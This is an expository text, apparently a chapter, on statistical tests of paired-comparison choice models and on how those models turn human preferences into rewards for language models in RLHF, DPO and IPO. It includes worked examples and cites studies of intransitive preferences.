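No model fits a sample exactly. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores miss each percentage in the running data by four points, and chance alone might explain a gap of that size. We test a model by comparing its misfit with the misfit that chance would produce if the model were true.

### From an axiom to a test

The test has four steps:

1. Turn the axiom into a constraint on choice probabilities.
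2. Find the probabilities that satisfy the constraint and fit the data best.
3. Measure how far the data are from those probabilities.
4. Calculate how often chance would produce a misfit at least this large if the constraint held.

For the Bradley–Terry model, the constraint is the product rule. Pearson's chi-square is a common measure of misfit. For each pair, we calculate

n × (observed share − fitted share)² / (fitted share × (1 − fitted share)),

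where n is the number of comparisons, and add up the results.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted | Misfit with 100 comparisons per pair | Misfit with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 64.0% | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| B over C | 60% | 64.0% | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| A over C | 80% | 76.0% | 0.88 | 8.8 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | 22.8 |

The Bradley–Terry model uses two score gaps to fit three percentages, which leaves one degree of freedom. If the model is true, the total exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so researchers usually reject a model above that value. Chance would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one at 100 comparisons per pair 13 percent of the time, so we can't reject the model with that much data. If the percentages stayed the same with more comparisons, the total would cross 3.84 at about 170 per pair and reach about 23 at 1,000. Chance would produce a total of 23 or more about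 twice in a million samples, so we would reject the model at 1,000 comparisons per pair.

Failing to reject the model at 100 comparisons is only weak support for it. If the true probabilities were 60, 60 and 80 percent, this test would detect the misfit only about a third of the time. But with enough data, a test will reject even a model whose errors are too small to matter, so researchers should also report the size of the misfit.

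*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) examines which data can reveal a misfit. With n options, the degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus (n − 1). If raters compare only A with B and B with C, no degrees of freedom remain, and a model with one score per option can fit any choices they make. The same is true of a data set with one pair of answers per prompt, unless the reward model makes the scores of different answers depend on one another.

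How often a test detects a violation also depends on the statistic it uses. The classical Kendall–Smith test counts the sets of three options whose majority choices form a cycle. In the running data the majorities rank A above B above C, so the count is zero, even with enough comparisons to reject the Bradley–Terry model. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 options with 10 comparisons per pair and a cyclic pattern among four of the options. Each comparison recorded a winner and a margin of victory. The Kendall–Smith test detected the pattern 8 percent of the time, barely more than the 5 percent expected by chance. A test that summed the squared misfits over all pairs detected it 82 percent of the time.

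When Singh and Davidov applied this second kind of test to nine seasons of professional basketball, it rejected the single-score model in every one. However, only about half of the teams involved in cycles one season were involved again the next, so the cycles were of little use for prediction. Singh and Davidov also propose a version of the test for the Bradley–Terry model, but they don't consider it fully satisfactory because it makes no special allowance for data that record only the winner.

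### Constraints that are inequalities

Transitivity constrains the choice probabilities through inequalities rather than equations. If the observed frequencies satisfy all the inequalities, the fit is perfect and no test is needed. Otherwise, the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of the permitted region, and the test statistic does not follow the ordinary chi-square distribution.

If the true probabilities lie on a flat part of the boundary, about half of all samples fall inside the region and have no misfit. The misfit of the rest follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so chance produces a given misfit half as often as that distribution alone implies. Near an edge or corner, several inequalities matter at once, so the correct distribution is a mixture of chi-square distributions with different degrees of freedom, called a chi-bar-square distribution. Its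 weights depend on the shape of the region near the best fit.

Suppose a rater compares each pair 100 times and chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a 70 times each. The table reports the misfit as a likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of the observed frequencies and the highest log-likelihood possible under the constraint.

| Constraint | Closest permitted percentages | Misfit | How often chance would produce it |
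|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 1.5 | 11% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 70, 70, 50 | 16.5 | About once in 40,000 samples |

The same choices are strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity but very little evidence against a mixture of rankings, so the rater may still have had a transitive preference on every occasion.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for intransitive preferences is an experiment that Tversky published in 1969. It used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. With prizes converted to 2007 dollars, the gambles ranged in equal steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Tversky argued that some people ignore small differences in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, but take the better chance when the difference is large. These people would therefore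 prefer each gamble to the next, but the last gamble to the first.

Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to such cycles, and had them compare every pair of gambles 20 times. He put other questions in between so that they would not just remember their answers. He treated a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, so the experiment tested weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed the data with the correct distribution for inequalities and found that only one of the violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years and fewer than 25 of this correction.

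Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the data against the random order model, which for five options means testing 20 triangle inequalities together. Six of the eight people violated at least one inequality, but only one person did so significantly. More violations did not always mean stronger evidence against the model. One person violated six inequalities, but chance would produce a misfit that large 34 percent of the time. Another violated only one, but this was slightly stronger evidence because chance would produce a misfit that large only 20 percent of the time.

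Counting cycles has the same weakness. In an example from the same article, someone prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, except in one pair. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle, whereas preferring 0 to 101 creates 100.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they didn't screen. Each student compared every pair 20 times in each of three sets of gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes, another gave every gamble the same average payoff, and a third offered prizes such as coffee and movie rentals. Of the 54 data sets, only two violated the model significantly, and both came from the same student. A test at the 5 percent level could produce two or three such results by chance.

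A test that almost never rejected anything would give the same result, so they checked its power. They drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the permitted region and simulated data from each. The test correctly rejected the random order model in 77 percent of cases, though it would do worse for someone whose choice probabilities were just outside the region. The method also found significant violations in four of 12 birds from an earlier experiment.

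These results show that a changing ranking can explain most of the data, but not that people have one, since a mixture that includes intransitive preferences might also fit.

### The dispute over independence

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives an example in which every set of answers is cyclic but the triangle inequalities hold. Suppose someone answers all three questions about A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 the person makes the opposite choices. Each of the first three choices is therefore made 66% of the time, almost the same as for someone who switches equally often between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. To tell these two people apart, researchers need to know which answers came from the same round.

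Regenwetter and colleagues analyzed only the percentages and assumed that a person's answers are independent draws from a mixture that stays the same throughout the experiment. Birnbaum tested this assumption on their data. If it were true, answers from two rounds close together should be no more alike than answers from two rounds far apart. But for 15 of the 18 students, answers tended to agree less the further apart the rounds were. At least 15 students would show this pattern by chance only 0.4 percent of the time.

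One student's choices show that percentages can miss a pattern within rounds. On four of the updated Tversky gambles, the student's majority choices formed a cycle, with majorities of 80, 85, 90 and 80 percent. These percentages violated the triangle inequalities, but not significantly (p = 0.09). However, the student made all four choices in the cycle in 12 of the 20 rounds. A ranking can agree with at most three of those choices, so if the student drew a new ranking for each question, the full cycle would appear in at most (3/4)⁴, or 32 percent, of rounds on average. Even at that rate, 12 or more cycles would occur in 20 rounds less than 1 percent of the time. Birnbaum cautions that five gambles contain five different sets of four, so there were several chances to find such a result.

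Whole rounds are hard to analyze because five gambles form ten pairs, so a round has 1,024 possible sets of answers, and 20 rounds are too few to estimate how common each one is. In a published reply, Regenwetter's team pointed out that this method also requires assumptions, namely that the rounds are independent and that the right answers are grouped together. Birnbaum acknowledges that a person's preferences might change during a round.

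The two sides disagree more about how to test transitivity than about transitivity itself. Birnbaum also considers the evidence from Tversky's gambles weak, and thinks most people in these experiments had a single transitive order but made errors when choosing. In an earlier study of 327 people choosing between similar gambles, he and a colleague estimated that about 1 percent had truly intransitive preferences among the three gambles they analyzed.

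### Where cycles do appear

Other gambles have produced stronger evidence. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna asked 100 people to compare the gambles in 11 sets of three, and then to repeat the comparisons. They designed the sets to produce cycles in people who choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. One set was X, Y and Z, described earlier. Someone following this rule would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

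Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found that for X, Y and Z, the number of people who gave the same cycle both times was zero for this cycle and 26 for the opposite one. To test transitivity, Birnbaum fitted the true-and-error model twice, once with all eight preference states and once with the shares of the two cyclic states set to zero. If the second fit is much worse, some people probably have cyclic preferences.

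| Set of gambles | Same cycle both times | Estimated share with a true cycle | 95% range | Increase in misfit without cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 26 people | 51% | 40–62% | 24.8 |
| Set 7 | 12 people | 34% | 19–52% | 12.8 |
| Set 10 | 17 people | 38% | 24–59% | 43.5 |

With two degrees of freedom, the threshold for rejecting transitivity is 5.99. This is, if anything, too strict, because shares can't fall below zero. The evidence is less secure for X, Y and Z, because even the full model, which allows cycles, fitted those answers badly (a misfit of 156 on 53 degrees of freedom). It fitted the other two sets adequately. Between the two rounds, people also ranked each set of gambles, which may have changed some preferences. Averaged over all 11 sets, about 18 percent of people seemed to have this cyclic preference.

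*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) applied specific models of how cycles arise to Tversky's data and four replications. In one model, a person compares gambles one feature at a time and adds up the advantages, but a large difference can count for disproportionately more than a small one. Suppose one step in the chance of winning matters half as much as one step in the prize, but four steps in the chance matter twice as much as four steps in the prize. The person then chooses the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles and the better chance when comparing the two extremes. In another model, the person can ignore differences below a threshold that varies at random.

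A model that violates weak stochastic transitivity fitted both well and best for two thirds of the people for whom the models make predictions. This is compatible with the earlier finding that mixtures of rankings fit most of the data, because the random order model is flexible enough to fit many choices that a more specific intransitive model also predicts. Models of changing rankings can violate weak stochastic transitivity too, so this result alone doesn't prove that preferences are intransitive. But Ranyard and colleagues also found strong evidence against transitive models for most people whose choices strongly supported the model that adds up advantages, under settings that violate weak stochastic transitivity or the triangle inequalities.

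### Testing the independence of irrelevant alternatives

To test whether other options affect the odds of choosing one option over another, we need choices from larger menus as well as from pairs. Suppose 100 raters choose from all three answers in the running example, and 50 choose A, 40 choose B and 10 choose C, the same shares as before. Among those who choose B or C, 80 percent choose B, but only 60 percent chose B over C in the pairwise comparisons.

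A chi-square test of the difference between 40 out of 50 and 60 out of 100 gives 6.0 on one degree of freedom. A value at least that large would occur by chance 1.4 percent of the time. The odds for the other two pairs hardly change. Since we could have picked any of the three pairs, we apply a simple correction and multiply 1.4 by three, which gives about 4 percent. The data are therefore moderate evidence against IIA. A mixture of rankings fits them exactly, as the earlier calculation with Falmagne's theorem showed.

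Experiments with people have found larger departures. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding a third option to a pair could increase the share of people choosing one of the original two, if the new option was clearly worse than that one but not the other. This attraction effect violates regularity as well as IIA, so no distribution over rankings can explain it.

The two language models that Chang and colleagues tested also violate IIA, because their choices fit no distribution over rankings and so can't fit Luce's model. But assuming IIA when it fails doesn't always make predictions much worse. In the sushi experiment described earlier, dropping the assumption improved accuracy by only about two percentage points.

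### Language models as raters

A consistent rater should prefer the same text whichever comes first. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, tested six language models on five kinds of text, using 100 texts of each. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well behind the leading models. Each model compared every pair in both orders. For short poems, GPT-4.1 mini's preference changed with the order on 39 percent of the pairs, and two further runs gave nearly identical figures.

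Li estimates error rates from the number of comparisons each text wins. If a model followed a ranking without errors, the best of 100 texts would win all 99 of its comparisons, the next would win 98, and so on. Errors bring these totals closer together, and Li finds the error rate that best reproduces the observed totals. For GPT-4.1 mini on poems, the estimated error rate is 13 percent. If the rate is allowed to vary with the order of the poems, the estimates are 15.5 percent when the better poem comes first and 10 percent when it comes second.

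These estimates don't explain the contradictions. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 13 percent, the model would contradict itself on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or 23 percent, of pairs. Using the separate error rates for each position gives 22 percent. The formula 2e(1 − e) cannot exceed twice the error rate e, yet whenever Li estimated an error rate below 20 percent, the share of contradictions was more than 2.9 times that rate. The assumption that every pair has the same error rate is therefore probably wrong. If the models mostly contradict themselves on texts of similar quality, many answers will change with the order of the texts, but the win totals will change little.

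Estimated error rates were mostly below 20 percent for slogans, poems and abstracts, and between 20 and 50 percent for meaningless text, where there may be no better option. They also depended on the prompt. Li tried leaving out the type of text, writing the prompt in Chinese and removing the instructions that set the model's role. On average, these changes raised Qwen's error rate by 66 percent of its original value, raised Claude's by 2.5 percent and lowered Gemini's by 18 percent, so a result for one prompt may not carry over to another. Different models also ranked the slogans very differently, and the highest correlation between any two models' rankings was 0.34.

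If a model changes its answer when two texts swap places, that doesn't show that its preferences are cyclic. A model that always picked the first text would produce a cycle whenever the questions showed A before B, B before C and C before A. To look for real cycles, researchers should ask every question several times in both orders and allow for errors in the answers.

If a rater has a fixed ranking and makes independent errors at rate e on every pair, the rater's answers to the three pairs among any three poems form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). This gives the 9 percent found earlier for an error rate of 10 percent. At 13 percent, about 11 percent of the 161,700 sets of three poems, or roughly 18,000, would form cycles even though the rater's preferences are transitive. The cycle rate is also half the rate at which the rater would reverse an answer to a repeated question. A cycle rate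 higher than that would be evidence against these assumptions taken together, although either cyclic preferences or unequal error rates could cause it.

### Changing the model after a rejection

A more flexible model will nearly always fit the original data better, so a better fit doesn't show that the change was right. The new model should also predict the choices for pairs that researchers left out of the fitting entirely, because a model can reproduce the choice percentages for a pair it was fitted to without learning anything that applies to other pairs.

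The conditions that the data violate suggest how to change the model. If choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but not the Bradley–Terry model, a different link function may be enough. In the running example with 1,000 comparisons per pair, we could choose a link that gives 60 percent for one step and 80 percent for two. This link would fit the three pairs perfectly, but so would other explanations. To test the link, we could add an answer D that loses to C 60 percent of the time. The new link predicts that B will beat D 80 percent of the time, while the logistic link predicts 69 percent.

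If choices violate strong but not moderate stochastic transitivity, the model should account for how similar the options are, as nested logit does. Nested logit can also explain the percentages in the running example by putting A and C in the same nest. Having raters choose among all three answers would test this explanation, because nested logit predicts that they will choose A 50 percent of the time, B 37 percent and C 13 percent, while Luce's model with the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths predicts 53, 30 and 17 percent.

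If a rater is influenced by position, researchers can add a fixed bonus for the option that comes first. If this adjustment works, researchers should be able to fit the scores and bonus to some pairs and then predict how the answers to other pairs change when the order changes. Li tried a related adjustment to the Bradley–Terry model, but the estimated bias was often at the edge of the range the method searched, so the results gave little reason to trust the adjustment.

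Another possibility is to replace the axioms. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, ICLR, 2026) starts from three conditions. The order in which options appear doesn't matter. The probabilities p(a,b) and p(b,c) together determine p(a,c) through some continuous function. And for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there must be another option that the first beats with that probability.

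The paper calls the second condition weak transitivity, but it differs from weak stochastic transitivity and is in some ways much stronger. Together, the three conditions imply that each option has a single score and that some increasing link turns score differences into probabilities. They therefore allow the running percentages but exclude the child with the pony and two bicycles, as well as raters influenced by position.

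A fourth axiom restricts how the score depends on an option's features. Under this axiom, if we know how changing each of two features separately affects the choice, we can work out the effect of changing both. The score is then a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. A looser version lets one feature affect how the others count. The resulting model first transforms each feature, for example by treating the number of dependents as either none or some, and then combines the results into a choice.

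Cousins and colleagues tested the model on decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The data came from 15 people in one study, 40 in another, and five simulated decision-makers whose rules the researchers knew. The researchers fitted a separate model to 70 percent of each person's comparisons and tested it on the other 30 percent. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
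|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley–Terry baseline | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model in the table uses the same logistic link as the Bradley–Terry model, so its advantage comes from how it turns features into scores. Logistic regression, which adds weighted features, was almost as accurate on the real decisions. Predictive accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to prefer the two-stage model for these people.

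The model's main advantage is that it can reveal rules that a weighted sum obscures. One simulated decision-maker gave patients a point for having any dependents and another for waiting more than six years, and the fitted model recovered both thresholds. In the model fitted to one real participant's choices, the expected gain in life years mattered only when a patient had no dependents. This model predicted 78 percent of the participant's choices, compared with 76 percent for logistic regression.

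Nobody knows this participant's true rule, so two more correct predictions in 100 can't confirm that the model matches it. A stronger test would be to ask the participant to compare new pairs of patients with very different expected gains in life years, first when both patients have dependents and then when neither does. If the model is right, the gains should affect only the second set of choices.

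## Turning a fitted model into a reward for language models

In RLHF, the choice model determines how raters' choices become rewards. Raters usually compare two answers from the reference model, which is the language model before preference training.

### The reward-model loss

Most answers appear in only one comparison, so developers can't estimate a separate score for each. Instead, a neural network calculates the score r(x,y) of answer y to prompt x from the text. Usually this network is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. If the rater chose answer w over answer l, the reward-model loss for that comparison is

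−ln σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic curve. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the rater's choice, so minimizing the average loss maximizes the likelihood. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. If developers train only the final layer, Liu and colleagues point out, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

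One objection is that reward models have far too few comparisons per answer for the Bradley–Terry model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with a public arena that ranked 130 language models using 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. They reply that a reward model doesn't estimate each score separately, because the same network scores every answer. They prove that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward is a smooth enough function of the text's features, the network's scores approach the true ones, up to a constant, as the data grow.

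The proof also gives a reason to avoid very lopsided pairs. Changing a predicted probability by half a percentage point changes the score gap by about 0.03 near 80 percent, but by about 0.5 near 99 percent.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained language model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability for the reference model. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

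average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the trained model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model has learned only from answers like those of the reference model, so its scores for very different answers may be wrong. Without a penalty, training could push the language model toward answers whose scores are mistakenly high. The penalty also helps prevent the language model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

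Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best π in three steps:

1. For a single prompt, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β over the trained model's answers.
2. Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, and define π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). These probabilities add up to 1, and the average in the first step equals KL(π, π*) − ln Z(x).
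3. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. The best choice is therefore π*.

The best language model thus gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). Developers can't calculate this directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. They usually approximate it with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the language model changes in each update.

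### How β magnifies a preference

For two answers a and b to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels and the odds are

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = (π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)) × e^((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β).

If raters choose a over b 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. With β = 1, the trained model's odds of giving a rather than b are also 4 to 1. With β = 0.5 the odds are 4², or 16 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 for most of their experiments and 0.5 for summarization.

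The table uses the Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the running data and assumes that the reference model gives A, B and C equal probabilities.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 30% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.001% |

The first row is also what Luce's model predicts if raters choose from all three answers at once. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues explain why (*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, 2023). If raters follow Luce's rule, e^reward is proportional to a probability distribution over answers, which they call the rater's implicit preference distribution. They used a distribution with two peaks to simulate 32,768 comparisons of numbers between −10 and 10, and a small neural network recovered both peaks. A smaller β makes the language model favor the strongest answers much more heavily than raters do.

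A small β also magnifies errors in the fitted reward. If raters chose A over B 60 percent of the time but the Bradley–Terry fit predicts 64 percent, then with β = 0.1 this four-point error raises the odds that the language model produces A rather than B from 58 to 1 to more than 300 to 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) finds that RLHF improves results when the reward measures the right thing and the goal is stable, but that it can amplify errors in the reward. When goals may change, the paper recommends keeping predictions separate from preferences and applying the preferences afterwards.

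But developers choose β, and can raise it if they don't trust the reward model. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Odds of a million to one therefore depend on a training setting and are weak evidence of how strongly people prefer one answer over another.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO runs the derivation backwards. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

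r(x,y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. Like any other shift in a prompt's scores, it has no effect on the choice probabilities, so

p(w,l) = σ(β ln(π*(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β ln(π*(l|x)/π_ref(l|x))).

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with π* replaced by the language model being trained. Developers can minimize it directly on the recorded comparisons, without using a separate reward model or generating new answers during training.

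Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by the probability that the rejected answer would be preferred, calculated from the current language model's implied rewards. This probability is 50 percent at the start and falls to 12 percent when the chosen answer's implied reward is 2 points higher than the rejected answer's. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

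Removing the reward model does not, in principle, limit which preferences DPO can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, any Bradley–Terry rewards correspond to some language model, up to a constant added to all rewards for the same prompt. In their tests on summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to a human-written one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

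### When some answers are random

The reward gap depends on the assumed noise. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and video game players on comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The score of a clip was the sum of the predicted rewards in it, and the choice probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry model with one change. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, which gives

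p(a,b) = 0.9 × σ(r(a) − r(b)) + 0.05.

If raters choose a over b 80 percent of the time, σ = 0.75/0.9 = 5/6, so the reward gap is ln 5 instead of ln 4. With β = 0.1, the odds rise from about one million to one to nearly ten million to one. The correction matters most when raters are nearly unanimous.

| Raters who choose a | Gap without random answers | Gap with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
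| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.49 |
| 95% | 2.94 | Infinite |

Christiano and colleagues explain that people sometimes make errors even when the better option is obvious. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the probability of an error approaches zero as the gap in scores grows, so a single mistake can distort the fitted scores. If a rater picks an option that scores 10 points lower, the loss is 10 under the plain model, but about 3 under a model that assumes 10% of answers are random.

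This is the tremble from the psychological models, added to noisy scores. It implies that people choose the worse option 5 percent of the time when the other is far better. In the lottery experiments described by Loomes and colleagues, people chose the clearly worse lottery only 1.4 percent of the time, which would correspond to answering at random about 3 percent of the time. The true-and-error model gave an error rate of about 10 percent for similar experiments, but that figure includes mistakes on close calls, which in Christiano and colleagues' model come mostly from the logistic noise.

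"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes, without estimating it, that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. The paper also tests six variations of its method, but none removes the allowance for random answers. Some allowance for slips seems reasonable, since the contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. To estimate the rate, developers could include pairs in which one option is obviously better and count the wrong answers.

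Even with this assumption, the model doesn't fit the data in the running example. From the two 60 percent figures, it predicts that A is preferred to C about 69 percent of the time, but the observed figure is 80 percent.

Researchers also use such errors to test learning methods. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates raters whose answers can have both logistic noise and a fixed probability of being reversed. Reversing 5 percent of answers has the same effect as making 10 percent of them random. The benchmark also includes short-sighted raters, who give more weight to the end of a clip.

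### Identity preference optimization

If raters always choose a over b, or if only one rater has compared them, the best-fitting reward gap in DPO is infinite, as it is for any option that never loses. The best fit then gives b a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty no longer keeps the language model close to the reference model. RLHF with a separate reward model is partly protected because, in practice, the reward model doesn't fit the choices perfectly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this imperfect fit as a source of regularization that DPO loses.

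Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 to solve this problem. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, IPO keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward with a win rate, the average probability that raters prefer the answer to one from the reference model. The best language model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × e^(win rate/β).

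A win rate can't exceed 1, so with β = 0.1 the reward can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Suppose the reference model gives only answers a and b, equally often, and raters choose a over b 80 percent of the time. An answer compared with itself counts as a tie, so a's win rate against the reference model is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65 and b's is 0.35. With β = 0.1, IPO favors a over b by e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, instead of a million to one. If raters always chose a, the odds would be e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, instead of infinite.

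Developers can train this without reinforcement learning by minimizing

(ln(π(w|x) / π(l|x)) − ln(π_ref(w|x) / π_ref(l|x)) − 1/(2β))²

over the recorded comparisons. With β = 0.1, every choice pulls the log odds toward a value 5 above those of the reference model, in favor of the winner. If a wins 80 percent of the time, the pulls average 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, which again gives odds of e³.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that DPO overfitted in a small synthetic experiment and IPO did not. IPO's derivation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, so the survey also calls it free of any preference model. But IPO still assumes a value for each percentage point of preference probability. In IPO, a rise from 50 to 60 percent is worth as much as a rise from 89 to 99 percent, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model the second rise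 is worth about six times as much.

An answer's win rate also depends on which answers it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the IPO solution that separates the effect of the reference model from that of how developers sample answers for comparison. In the earlier example of a draft B, its misspelled copy C and an unrelated answer A, A beats B 55 percent of the time and C 60 percent, and B beats C 90 percent. If all three are equally common among the opponents, B comes first with a win rate of 62 percent to A's 55. If C makes up only a tenth of the opponents and A and B share the rest equally, A comes first with 53 percent to B's 52. The Bradley–Terry fit also depended on the mix of opponents in this example, so switching to IPO doesn't remove the problem.

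*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both DPO and IPO control only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the reference model gives each answer 10 percent, a language model that gives them 1.48 and 0.01 percent meets IPO's target ratio of 148 to 1 exactly, although most of their probability has moved to answers that nobody compared.

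*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a fixed target can also leave the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one. If the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to give the rejected answer, multiplying the chosen answer's odds by 148 still leaves the rejected answer almost seven times as likely. IPO's penalty is meant to limit how far the language model moves, and developers can lower β to allow larger changes. But β applies to every pair, so a value low enough to correct this pair also allows larger changes elsewhere.

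### When only the order matters

Developers sometimes use the rewards without training the language model on them. In best-of-N sampling, they draw several answers, score them and show the user the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters here, so the method picks the same answer whether the scores are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10.

Sun and colleagues therefore argue that the Bradley–Terry model is reasonable but not necessary. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from one answer alone, whether that answer won its comparison, and using the predicted log odds of winning as the answer's score. In the running example, A, B and C score 0.85, 0 and −0.85, the same order as in the Bradley–Terry fit.

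Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that predicts raters' choices accurately enough ranks most pairs correctly, provided raters err less often when the two responses differ more in quality and are reliable on most pairs. The proof doesn't require a logistic link. They compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two data sets, and report that the classifiers were effective.

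The classifier depends on fair pairing. Suppose A faces only B and wins 60 of 100 comparisons, while B also faces a much weaker answer and wins 90 of 100. Including its 40 wins against A, B has won 130 of 200 comparisons, or 65 percent, so the classifier ranks B above A. The Bradley–Terry model ranks A first because it accounts for the strength of their opponents. Random pairing avoids this problem.

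More recent work also supports looser assumptions. Alovisetti and colleagues (2026) show that a learner can recover a ranking without knowing the exact distribution of the noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model, so developers can relax the Bradley–Terry assumptions without abandoning the model. Neither result shows that the size of a reward gap is unimportant in RLHF.

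With the penalty, the size of the gaps between scores matters greatly. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives three answers equal probabilities. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 favor the best answer over the second by 2.7 to 1, while scores of 0, 1 and 10 favor it by about 8,100 to 1. Changing β could correct for this if one set of scores were a multiple of the other, but no single β can undo a transformation that stretches some gaps more than others. Developers who only pick the best of several answers can therefore do without the Bradley–Terry model. Those who use RLHF or DPO need some rule for turning choice frequencies into score gaps, and they should check how much their results depend on that rule.

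Sun and colleagues also recommend comparing answers to different prompts. Such answers tend to differ more in quality, which should make the better one easier to spot. In their example with normally distributed scores and logistic errors, doubling the spread of the scores raises the share of correct choices from 67 to 78 percent. The argument assumes that a given difference in quality is as easy to see between answers to different prompts as between answers to the same prompt, which may not be true when raters compare a poem with a program.

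### What the rater is judging

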